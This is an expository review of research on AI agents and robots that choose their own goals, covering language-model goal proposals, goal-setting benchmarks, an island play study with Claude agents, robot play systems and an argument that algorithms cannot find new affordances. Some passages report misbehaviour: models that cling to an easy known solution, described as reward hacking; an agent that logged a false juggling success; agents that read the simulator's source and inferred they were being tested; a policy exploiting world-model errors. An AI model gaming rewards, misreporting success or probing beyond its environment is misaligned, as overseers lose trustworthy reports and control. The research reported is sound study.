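Goals that come from a language model may not seem like the agent's own, because the model recombines ideas that people have written a great deal about, such as stacking blocks and making diamond tools. The designers also steer the model. In LIBERO-PRO, the prompt for RATs lists the objects and relations that a goal may use, names the objects the robot can pick up reliably, and rules out stacking because the simulator doesn't support it. A goal like "butter on the plate" therefore combines items from the designers' list, even if nobody typed it in. OMNI-EPIC's model has more freedom because it can write new objects and rules, but only ones its simulator can represent.

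One reply is that people borrow their goals too. A child who wants to build a sandcastle has usually seen one, but the goal is still the child's own. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022), Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues suggest treating a language model's knowledge as "culturally-accumulated common sense". They connect this with an approach named after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which a social partner teaches the agent language and arranges the world to make exploration easier.

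This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a goal must have no outside source to be the agent's own. But it doesn't show that these agents use borrowed goals the way children do. A child may start on a sandcastle, discover that digging the moat is more fun, and want to dig a canal the next day. In RATs, experience changes which tasks seem new and feasible, and recent successes and failures in the prompt can influence the next proposals. But the model's weights don't change, so its underlying standard for what is interesting stays the same.

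An agent that borrows goals from a language model will also miss some that people have rarely written about. The model would be unlikely to propose goals based on the nine unexpected affordances that Manoury and colleagues' wheeled robot found, since those depended on that particular robot and room. An agent could take familiar goals from the model and add goals based on unfamiliar effects in its own records.

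Experiments could partly answer whether an agent has made borrowed goals its own. A researcher could give two copies of the same agent different experiences, then check whether the copies set different kinds of goals, beyond what their different skills would explain.

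## Testing whether an agent sets its own goals and learns from them

Most benchmarks can't show whether an agent sets its own goals, because they assign the goal. A typical robot benchmark names a task, such as putting the butter on the plate, and counts how often the robot succeeds. A robot that ignored the butter and taught itself to spin the plate would score zero. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests measure what a model can do, but not what it tends to do when nobody directs it. Psychology has much the same gap, since most experiments on how people learn also assign the goal.

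### Games that hide their goal

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, looks like an exception. Players get no instructions and must act to find out what the controls do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, lists "goal-setting" among the abilities they test and defines it as the ability to "identify interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions".

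But the games test whether an agent can infer a goal that the designers chose, not whether it can set its own. Under the scoring rules in *VISTA* (2026), an agent gets full credit for a level if it finishes in as many actions as first-time human players needed, slightly more if it uses fewer, and none if it doesn't finish. An agent that reached a goal of its own without finishing the level would therefore get no credit.

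AI systems have become very good at this. In September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserves its earlier reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that this score also depended on a special setup, and that the winner of a separate competition for offline systems scored 72.56%.

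Earlier models scored low partly because of how people tested them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level. The text versions aren't exact copies, but the result suggests that some of the difficulty came from reading the grid rather than working out the goal.

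None of these scores tells us what Astra would do at a table with a drawer, three blocks and no way to win.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to let the agent choose its goals, and every choice should earn the same external reward. The test also has to check what the agent learns, because a robot arm could choose to press a button repeatedly and learn nothing else.

The experimenter therefore also needs to test the agent later on goals it didn't pick. The agent must not know about the test in advance, because its practice would then be preparation for a task that someone else set.

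A capable model might pass this test without having learned anything from its free time, so a fair comparison uses an identical agent with no experience of that world. Comparing the first agent with a third that had the same amount of practice on random or assigned goals would show whether choosing its own goals helped more than other practice would have.

Tests of language models also need to account for suggestions in the prompt. An agent that explores after its prompt tells it to be curious may only be following instructions. The experimenter can remove the suggestion and see whether the behaviour changes.

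### The potion game with people

In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) designed a game mainly to measure how players choose goals. The player is an alchemist who can brew six potions. In each round, the player picks a potion and adds two or four ingredients to a cauldron. The right ingredients in the right order fill a flask. Each potion has a choice of four ingredients, and each ingredient can be used only once, so a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24.

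The 175 participants, all university students, practised each potion twice and then chose freely for 144 rounds. They then took an unannounced test in which they had to make each potion four times without feedback. The test also included two new potions whose recipes they could work out from the others. The students earned course credit for taking part, but nothing extra for learning a recipe.

The students succeeded in 40% of the free rounds and 64% of the test rounds with familiar potions. The test score is higher because they spent many of the free rounds guessing at recipes they didn't know yet. Many stayed with one potion until they solved it, often trying the recipes in a fixed order, and then moved on. After solving all six, some kept rotating through them, as if to rehearse.

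Learning progress helped explain these choices, but not when measured the usual way, as a change in success rate. A player who has tried 18 of the 24 recipes for a potion without success still has a success rate of zero, but has only six recipes left to try. Molinaro and colleagues call this latent learning progress and measured it by the share of recipes still untried, which falls to zero once the player finds the right one.

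They then compared several formulas for predicting which potion a student would pick next. A formula that combined latent progress with past performance best described about 63% of the students, and one that also included related recipes best described another 22%. A formula based on ordinary learning progress best described only 12%. The students tended to pick unsolved potions with few recipes left to rule out.

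Latent progress could keep our arm from giving up on stacking three blocks before its first success. But the measure works in the potion game because there are at most 24 recipes, and one failure permanently rules a recipe out. An arm can move in endless ways, and a good movement sometimes fails by chance.

Not all the students explored. Molinaro and colleagues sorted them into four groups. The largest, with 75 students, succeeded in 59% of the free rounds and 86% of the test rounds. A group of eight mostly repeated a few potions they had already solved, often the easier ones. They succeeded in 67% of the free rounds, more than any other group, but in only 46% of the test rounds.

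All the students picked from a list of six potions. The game can show which goals an agent prefers and what it learns by pursuing them, but not whether it can come up with a goal that isn't on the list.

### The potion game with language models

In March 2026, Molinaro, August and colleagues ran five models 50 times each on a text version of the game. The prompt explained the rules and listed the results of all earlier rounds, so a model could learn in context. One of them, Centaur, is a language model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

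| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success in the free rounds | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Success in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Success with the two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
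| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Spread of choices (entropy, at most 1.79) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

Four of the six potions have two ingredients, so a player choosing at random would pick a two-ingredient potion 67% of the time. The last row measures how evenly a player spread its choices. The students' 1.67 is equivalent to dividing the rounds equally among about five potions, while GPT-5's 0.12 is close to choosing a single potion every time.

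GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one easy recipe and repeated it. Their success in the free rounds looked better than the students', but the surprise test showed that they had learned little. Both models had a median test score of 17%, which is what a player would score by knowing one of the six recipes and failing at the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but usually one it never managed to make. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Centaur switched potions more often than people do and learned little.

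Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the students. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as they did, and it learned nearly every recipe. But its runs were much more alike than the students were, with a standard deviation in test scores of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for the students. On a combined measure of goal choice, runs of every model were further from the nearest student than the students were from each other. This is a demanding standard, since 50 runs of one model are more like one person playing 50 times than like 50 different people.

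Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking, meaning that the models kept using a solution they already knew to get positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because nobody had asked the models to learn all the recipes, and the prompt described a game "where you create potions", which they did. But nobody had asked the students either, and most of them learned several. The experiment is much better evidence of what these models do by default than of what they could do if someone asked them to learn.

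### Changing the prompt and the game

Molinaro and colleagues changed the experiment to see whether the models would behave differently. They asked some models to reason step by step, and told some to answer as a university student would. They also replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and then with invented words. The table shows success in the surprise test for the three models tested in all these versions.

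| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 99% | 22% | 19% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 32% | 38% |
| Answering as a student | 98% | 23% | 20% |
| Acrobatic moves | 96% | 25% | 23% |
| Invented words | 98% | 28% | 22% |

Reasoning helped Qwen3 the most, and the model repeated the same potion 69% of the time instead of 94%. GPT-5 became even more repetitive. Claude's success in the free rounds rose from 7% to 45% with acrobatic moves, but it still repeated its last choice 96% of the time. Turning off most of the randomness in the models' answers made little difference except to Centaur, which became extremely repetitive. Limiting the models' memory to as few as 12 earlier rounds hardly changed which goals they chose.

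The students had played a visual game in a web browser, so Molinaro and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 play it in a browser, with the same instructions. The instructions explicitly allowed players to repeat a potion or choose a different one. GPT-5.4 repeated its last choice 84% of the time and scored 18% on the surprise test.

The models were also tested on a completely different game, in which players fill nets with crabs, fish or octopuses. Switching to another animal means losing what is already in the net, and people tend to stick with their first choice for too long. Gemini and Qwen3 did this about as much as people, and GPT-5 did it more. Claude switched animals in only 10 of 40 runs, and just once in each of those. Gemini's similarity to people is hard to interpret because the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

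These results are a reason to test the language models that propose goals for agents such as RATs. They don't show that such agents fail, because RATs doesn't leave the final choice to the model. The newer models that have since replaced GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also choose differently.

### Thirty hours on an island

An agent in the potion game can only pick from a menu. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant much more freedom by connecting it to a body on a simulated island. The resulting agent, Eko, receives the positions and shapes of objects as text and can move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. Eko has to discover for itself that new cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough.

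Thirteen copies of the assistant, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours on the island without a task. Every hour, the island returned to its starting state and the assistant lost its working context. Only a folder of files carried over, including a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques.

The agents stacked towers, climbed, and laid out mandalas, letters and constellations on the ground. One spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop, and bowled the rock at ten cubes. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Some also rested, answering each automatic message with only a full stop.

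Cloos and colleagues argue that these activities show four signs of play found in the literature on people and animals: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and loose commitment to goals. One agent built a monument, put eight cubes around it, and challenged itself to hop from cube to cube without touching the ground. Cloos and colleagues describe behaviour and leave open whether the agent enjoys it.

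In one episode, an agent corrected its own test for success. It had written a program to juggle two cubes, and the program counted 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent worked out that it had been grabbing the cubes back just after letting go, cancelled the record, and tried again under stricter rules. By then it had logged an earlier, equally doubtful success and built a monument to it.

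All 13 agents started identical but developed different habits. This suggests that an agent's history can shape what it wants to do, though differences in skill may explain much of the variation. Agent 12 made a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. It was also the only agent that never got onto a platform, because it had noted early that jumping was useless for climbing.

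### What the agents had learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave each experienced agent four tasks, with an hour and a fresh island for each. They compared the results with those of 13 agents that had the same model and instructions but blank memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two (highest: 16) | 2 of 13 built more than two (highest: 6) |
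| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |

The agents hadn't known about these tasks during their 30 hours. With only 13 agents in each group, the evidence for any one task is moderate. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 to 2 in the first task would occur about 4% of the time.

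The memory files are the only difference between the groups, so researchers can edit them to find out what an agent has learned. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files, then ran the agent five times on each task with the edited files and five times with the originals. The island starts with only enough cubes for two towers. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores stayed the same.

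Erasing a note could also help. Agent 7 had falsely recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after Cloos and colleagues removed the note. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body only about two centimetres, and had advised against wasting time on climbing. The memory file came with instructions to mark uncertain claims and rewrite disproven ones, but an agent that believes jumping is useless has little reason to test it again.

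Agents also found a technique that the designers didn't know their simulator allowed. A block thrown straight up from the ground can't reach the top of the Spire, even at full speed. Six agents discovered that a block thrown during a jump also picks up the speed of the jump. Agent 9 tested this by throwing blocks upward, always at the same low speed. A block thrown from the ground reached a height of 8.8 units, one thrown while the agent was rising in a jump reached 25.6, and one thrown while it was falling reached only 8.1. The lower height is expected if the block also picks up the agent's downward speed.

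Another AI system had added the rule while writing the simulator's code. Erasing the technique increased the time agent 1 needed to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But the agent then put more objects there, apparently because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

The experiment lacks a group that spent 30 hours on random or assigned tasks. Random practice did little for RATs, but on the island, any 30 hours of activity might have produced equally useful notes. Even an inexperienced agent could succeed by luck. One finished two towers and decided that the job was done, but kept exploring because of the automatic messages. It then noticed that moving the rock had produced a new cube, and it ended up with five towers.

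### How much the setup suggested

Eko's instructions included a file called SOUL.md, which described an agent that was "naturally curious", got bored easily, and loved exploring and learning. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This check is useful but doesn't remove every hint. The agents still had the memory files, whose instructions asked for techniques that would be useful later, and whenever they stopped, they still received a message asking them to continue doing whatever they wanted. Without such messages, the model often ends its turn and waits for a person. In earlier trials without hourly resets, agents fell into idle loops after a few hours. So although the agents chose what to do, the messages and resets kept them active. No one tested what these five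 agents had learned.

The choice of model mattered more than the curiosity file. With the full instructions, five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. A prompt that asks for curiosity is therefore not enough to produce this behaviour. Most of it must come from Claude's training, which would also explain why an agent on an empty island thinks of bowling.

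An agent might also behave differently if it realises that someone is studying it. In early runs, some agents read the simulator's source code, and others worked out from nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Cloos and colleagues then blocked the agents' access to everything except the island.

Language models did most of the classifying. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities of agents that were also running on Claude Opus 4.7, partly by reading what the agents had written about themselves. This is risky because, as the juggling episode shows, an agent's notes can describe an achievement that never happened. Recorded positions independently confirm some of the labels, such as which agents climbed the Spire. The scores on the four tasks don't have this problem because they are counts of blocks and seconds.

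The ratings of play are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5 compared ten-hour runs by three Claude models without knowing which model produced each run, and it scored Opus 4.7 about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5. But each total is the sum of the scores for all the episodes Opus 5 found, so an agent that does more gets a higher total even if its episodes are no more playful.

One of the three was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that stuck to the first potion on the list. On the island, it showed all four signs of play to some degree. Because the same model can look fixated in one experiment and playful in another, neither result alone is a good guide to how it chooses goals in general. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have since been replaced too, and their successors would need to be tested separately because the models in this study differed so much.

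## Why complex real-world tasks remain hard

Most systems that find their own goals have worked only in simulators or at tidy laboratory tables. On Eko's island, for example, the simulator supplied the position of every cube. A robot in a kitchen has to work out where things are from its own sensors, among hundreds of objects, some of them fragile.

### The REAL competitions

Robots that learn through free play have struggled even in settings much simpler than a kitchen. In the Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning (REAL) competitions, a simulated arm faces a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. The arm first plays, with no task and no outside reward. It then sees a picture of the objects in a different arrangement and has to recreate that arrangement. AIcrowd's *Welcome to REAL Robots 2020!*, a post on the website that hosted the competitions,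 describes 15 million time steps of play, or about 21 hours, followed by 50 pictures to match.

The "Golden Rule" in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* barred entrants from using the scoring function, or a variant of it, as a training reward. In 2020 the organisers explained on AIcrowd that entrants also couldn't reward the arm for moving closer to the cube, because they weren't supposed to build in the knowledge that the cube would matter. This makes the start hard, because the arm has to hit the cube by chance at least once before an intrinsic reward can bring it back to the cube.

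In the first round in 2019, entrants could build in object recognition, but it didn't help them much. AIcrowd's *round 1 completed* reports that the best score, 0.235, came from controllers that kept the arm still. Moving at random scored about 0.100, because many goals left some objects roughly where they already were and random pushes made the score worse. One team's learning system reached 0.134, but after the deadline. *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports that 75 people signed up and there were six finalists.

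The 2020 edition was easier, but only two teams made valid entries in its first round. The organisers also tested their own system, REAL-X, mostly with just the cube. *An open-ended learning architecture to face the REAL 2020 simulated robot competition* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works. REAL-X tries out movements, stores a picture of the table before and after each one, and later searches for a chain of stored movements that leads from the current picture to the goal. A cube exactly on target scores 1, and every 5 cm of error halves the score.

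| What the designers supplied | Random actions, no learning | REAL-X, random play | REAL-X, play that favours movements likely to change something |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The cube's position and a ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.216 | not tested |
| Camera images and a ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Camera images only | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

These scores aren't comparable with those from 2019, when there were three objects. REAL-X did as well with camera images as with exact positions, but much worse when it had to control the arm's joints directly instead of using the ready-made push. The arm would score 0.149 if it left the cube about 14 cm from the target every time. REAL-X learned to knock the cube off the shelf but never learned to put it onto the shelf.

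More practice would probably not have helped much. With the ready-made push, most of the improvement came in the first 2,000 movements, and the score levelled off after about 8,000. In the last column, the arm hit the cube in about half of its movements by the end, compared with one in six for random play, but this barely raised the score. Cartoni and colleagues conclude that the arm needed to find more useful movements, such as ones that reach the shelf.

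### Too many outcomes to try

Ten objects that can each be in any of 20 places have about 10 trillion arrangements. A robot that made a new one every second would need over 300,000 years to try them all, and nearly all of them would be useless. Even a second object was a serious problem for REAL-X, which scored 0.095 with two objects, not far above the 0.060 for random actions. It met new arrangements most of the time, and pushing one object sometimes moved the other.

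Better models have eased this obstacle more than any other, because a model trained on human writing can suggest sensible things to do with a towel or a carrot. In Google DeepMind's AutoRT (2024), an early example on real robots, a language model proposed tasks and rejected those that weren't feasible.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to let a real robot arm play for 30 hours with a bowl, a carrot, a toy polar bear, two blocks and a towel. A vision-language model proposes a short task from an image of the table, such as putting the carrot in the bowl. A second model, which turns images and instructions into movements, attempts the task. The first model also words some tasks oddly, because unfamiliar instructions make the arm behave in more varied ways. The arm could play unattended for up to eight hours. At other times, people occasionally checked on it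 and reset the scene.

PlayWorld's designers still shaped its tasks by including patterns such as "put this near that" in the prompt. PlayWorld also keeps every recording, whether or not the arm followed the instruction. Its tasks therefore have no test of achievement, so they are not quite goals by the definition used here.

Yin and colleagues had considered a purer form of curiosity, in which the arm would choose the actions that most reduce its world model's uncertainty. They found this hard to run reliably on a real robot because the uncertainty, which served as the reward, kept shifting as the model learned. This made the arm harder to monitor and keep safe. Varied instructions from a language model worked well enough without this reward.

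*CAFE* (November 2026) describes a robot that has to notice which things in a scene call for action, without being given a specific goal, a list of target objects or a sequence of actions. It keeps a memory of the scene, uses it to form a task, and updates the memory with the result before choosing the next task.

### Knowing whether an attempt worked

Outside a simulator, a robot usually has to rely on a model to judge from camera images whether it has succeeded, and the model's mistakes do the most damage when the goal is hard. Suppose an arm opens a jar in 5 of 100 attempts, and the model wrongly counts one failure in ten as a success. The model will then count about 14 or 15 successes, of which nine or ten are false. An arm trained on those results will mostly learn behaviour that looks successful but doesn't open the jar.

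In PlayWorld, for example, Yin and colleagues also trained a world model on human demonstrations, nearly all of which succeeded. Its most common mistake was to predict success when the real attempt had failed. When they trained a policy inside that model, the policy learned to exploit these mistakes, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

Automatic judgement can be good enough for familiar tasks. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a vision-language model judges each attempt from a pair of images, and the robot practises more often on tasks where it has recently done badly. Across eight real tasks, success rose from 55% to 71.9%. People scored those results independently, so the gain isn't just due to lenient automatic scoring. But the robot chose its tasks from a list written in advance, whereas an agent that invents its own goals must also work out how to check whether it has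 achieved them.

A robot may need more than cameras to judge whether it has succeeded, because they can't easily show whether a lid is tight or a grip is slipping. *ENPIRE* (2026), in which coding agents write programs that help real robots practise, reports that gripper force readings were crucial for detecting slips in precise tasks. A robot with its own goals would have to work out which of its sensors can reveal success.

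### Slow trials and untidy tables

Practice on a real robot takes a long time. *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a simulated hand to turn a cube to any requested orientation. After 344 million frames of practice, the hand got within 34 degrees of the target in 87% of trials. At 30 frames a second, a real hand would need more than four months of continuous practice to collect as many.

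Learning is also harder when objects stay where the last attempt left them. Most reinforcement learning experiments put everything back after each attempt, but the REAL rules didn't allow this, except that objects returned automatically if they fell off the table. Cartoni and colleagues describe this seemingly minor detail as one of the most important parts of the challenge. Every time the arm touches the cube, the next attempt starts from a new situation, so it is hard to build up knowledge about any one situation.

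Models have partly eased the problem of resetting a scene. In PlayWorld, the vision-language model checks whether an object is drifting out of reach and has the arm bring it back if it is. ENPIRE's coding agents write whole reset routines that check for failure and try again. This works for carrots and blocks, but no routine can reverse a permanent change such as cracking an egg.

A robot can save time by practising inside a learned world model. Yin and colleagues trained one on PlayWorld's recordings to predict video of what the arm's actions will do. The table shows how much its predictions differed from real video, on a standard measure where lower is better.

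| Training data | Successful attempts | Missed grasps | Sliding objects | Collisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, robot play has little advantage for successful attempts but a clear one when something goes wrong. This is probably because the robot fails often, and in the same ways that other robot policies fail. The world model also predicted how well 18 policies would do on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual success rates.

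Practice inside this model raised real-world success rates by up to 65% in two tasks. The paper describes this figure in one place as a gain over the original policy and in another as a gain over practice in a weaker world model. The arm learned through play how objects behave, which made it better at the tasks, but people had chosen those tasks, and the reward came from a small set of demonstrations.

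Another shortcut is to rebuild the scene in a simulator. *RESET* (2026) starts from one demonstration. A coding agent writes a program for the task, tests it in the rebuilt scene and corrects its failures. In one case, the arm held an apple beside a bowl instead of over it, so the agent replaced a single movement with a series of attempts at lower and lower heights. The finished programs ran unchanged on real robots, covering all eight tasks on three of the four robots. As in PlayWorld's two tasks, a person supplied the goal.

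### Long chains of skills

Clearing a table or making tea takes many steps. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the whole chain works only 35% of the time:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

For a chain of about ten steps to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. Real robots are often far less reliable. The skills in *Find Something You Can't Do* worked 71.9% of the time on average, and a chain of three skills at that rate would succeed 37% of the time. Even with the skills it had learned in play, RATs' real robot arm picked up a cube in only 17 of 40 trials.

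Chains also make the later steps slow to learn. Suppose a robot succeeds at each of the first nine steps 90% of the time and at the tenth 10% of the time. It would need ten attempts on average to complete the tenth step if it could start there, but about 26 if it has to get through the other nine first.

The best remedy is for the agent to notice a failed step and try it again. The table assumes that the agent can retry each step once and that a failure does no lasting harm.

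| What the robot does about failures | Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 90% | 35% |
| Notices half of them and retries | 94.5% | 57% |
| Notices all of them and retries | 99% | 90% |

Retrying is very effective, but only with a reliable test after every step.

ENPIRE prompts its coding agents to reach a 100% success rate over every 50 attempts in a row, but a single run of 50 successes is consistent with a true success rate as low as 94%. At that rate, all the steps in a ten-step task would succeed only 54% of the time.

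### Changes the robot didn't cause

The objects in PlayWorld stay where they are until the arm moves them. In a kitchen, people put cups away, a cat jumps on the table, and the light changes. Any of these changes can look like a result of the robot's actions. Learning progress helped Forestier and colleagues' simulated arm ignore animals that wandered at random, because the arm never got better at moving them with practice. But people have habits, and if someone clears the table every evening just as the robot is practising, the robot's success rate at "table clear" may rise steadily without any help from the robot.

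A robot can guard against this by sometimes doing nothing and recording what happens anyway. But this takes a lot of time if the skill is new and rarely works. Suppose a cup ends up in the sink 5% of the time when the robot waits and 7% of the time when it tries to put the cup there. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the robot would need about 2,200 attempts and 2,200 periods of waiting. If each lasts a minute, testing this one goal would take about three days.

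A language model can shorten the work by ruling out goals that are obviously beyond the robot, such as changing the weather. But general knowledge isn't enough to determine who moved a particular cup. To work that out, the robot needs to track the people around it as well as its own actions.

### Forgetting, and remembering mistakes

According to Cartoni and colleagues, the difficulties of the 2019 competition included exploration, learning to recognise objects, and "catastrophic interference", in which learning a new skill damages an old one. They point out that researchers usually study these problems separately, while a robot that learns by free play faces them all at once.

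One way to avoid forgetting is to change the policy as little as possible. PlayWorld's arm plays with a fixed policy and learns only afterwards, from all its recordings together, so it can't overwrite a skill during play, but it also doesn't get better at playing. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, the robot learns a correction to an existing policy and trains on old demonstrations mixed with new experience, which should also limit forgetting.

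Skills saved as code, as in Voyager and RATs, don't degrade when the agent learns something new. But written memories can also preserve mistakes. The island agent, for example, recorded jumping as useless and never climbed anything. A robot like CAFE's, which chooses its next task from its memory of the scene, could have the same problem. If it wrongly records that a cupboard is locked, it may never try the door again. The obvious remedy is to retest old beliefs from time to time, but on a real robot every retest requires another trial.

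### Physical danger and supervised play

Curiosity gives a robot no reason to be careful. A robot that tries something new every minute for 30 hours makes 1,800 attempts, and if one attempt in a thousand breaks something, that means about two breakages. PlayWorld limits how far each joint can move and keeps the arm within a small area. These limits suit a laboratory table, but Yin and colleagues say that working outside a controlled laboratory is still an open challenge.

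He et al. argue that safe play is hard to define with rules but easy to demonstrate. In PlayPolicy, a person wears a glove that controls a robot hand and plays with a cube for some minutes, with no goal in mind. The robot learns to imitate this play, then plays by itself for about five hours. Recordings of its play are used to train a world model. To reach a requested orientation, the system generates 1,024 possible continuations of its play, uses the model to predict where each would leave the cube, and starts on the best one. It then observes the cube and plans again.

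The table shows how often the real hand got the cube close enough to the requested orientation within two minutes.

| How the hand moved | Within 23° | Within 34° | Within 46° |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random joint movements | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random turns of the cube, at the speed of play | 6.3% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Learned play, ignoring the goal | 20.9% | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned play, with planning | 68.6% | 90.0% | 97.1% |

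A few minutes of human play gave the hand a much better way to explore than random movement, and hours of its own practice made that play useful for reaching goals. He and colleagues call the hardware results provisional. The hand also had help from a camera that tracked the cube by tags stuck to it.

One paper claims that rewards for novelty or prediction error don't encourage the steady, safe contact that handling objects requires. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't yet include the planned comparison with a curiosity reward.

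PlayWorld's arm gets its tasks from a language model and can play with any object on the table that its existing policy can handle. PlayPolicy's hand doesn't propose goals. It learns a delicate skill from a person's example, and would probably need someone to show it how to play safely with a kitchen knife.

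## The argument that no algorithm can find new goals

Better engineering may solve the practical problems of slow trials, unreliable tests and breakable cups. But *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that only living things can discover new affordances and choose their own goals. On this view, a robot that runs on an ordinary computer program will never do either, however good its sensors or training.

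### The argument in steps

Their main example is an engine block. Its makers meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles, or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can list the uses of an object in advance. There may not be infinitely many, but they depend on who is using the object and what they want, and both keep changing.
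2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy, which tells you nothing about whether its corners will crack a coconut.
3. An algorithm, meaning any procedure that a standard computer can run, works only with the categories and rules that its designers gave it, openly or by implication. It can recombine these but can't add to them.
4. An algorithm therefore can't discover a truly new affordance.
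5. Organisms do discover new affordances. They are therefore not algorithms, and an algorithm can't match their general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm's world to a box of LEGO. The bricks allow a vast number of constructions, but someone has defined every brick and every way of joining two of them. Once you add sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can list all the possible pieces.

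According to this argument, learning doesn't help, because it relies on categories the learner already has. Someone who sees many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black already has the categories "raven" and "black". Similarly, a program that keeps updating its estimate of how well engine blocks work as paperweights will never discover that they can also crack coconuts.

### Searching without a list

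The first two steps are plausible. But a search needs only a way to produce things to try and a way to recognise success, not a list of results. If a robot arm has 20 basic actions, there are about 10⁶⁵ sequences of 50 actions. The designer who wrote the 20 actions doesn't know what most of those sequences would do to an engine block, but the arm can still try some of them and observe the results.

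The argument also goes from "no algorithm can list every use" to the much stronger claim that no algorithm can find a new one. Similarly, no program can produce a complete and correct list of all the programs that run forever, but programmers have tools that correctly identify many of them.

Roli and colleagues compare their result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that certain formal systems of arithmetic always leave some true statements unproved. They grant that number theory still works for most problems, and that scientists can always extend a model of an organism to include behaviour it had missed. Jaeger likewise says in *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk from February 2026, that computers can simulate living things but can't capture everything an organism might do. This supports the claim that no algorithm will find every use of an engine block, though no person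 will find every use either.

Roli and colleagues do discuss a robot that searches for a way to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it isn't clear how the robot would tell that this matters and that the block having moved to the left doesn't. It may need several such discoveries, none of which brings it visibly closer to an open coconut. They conclude that success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

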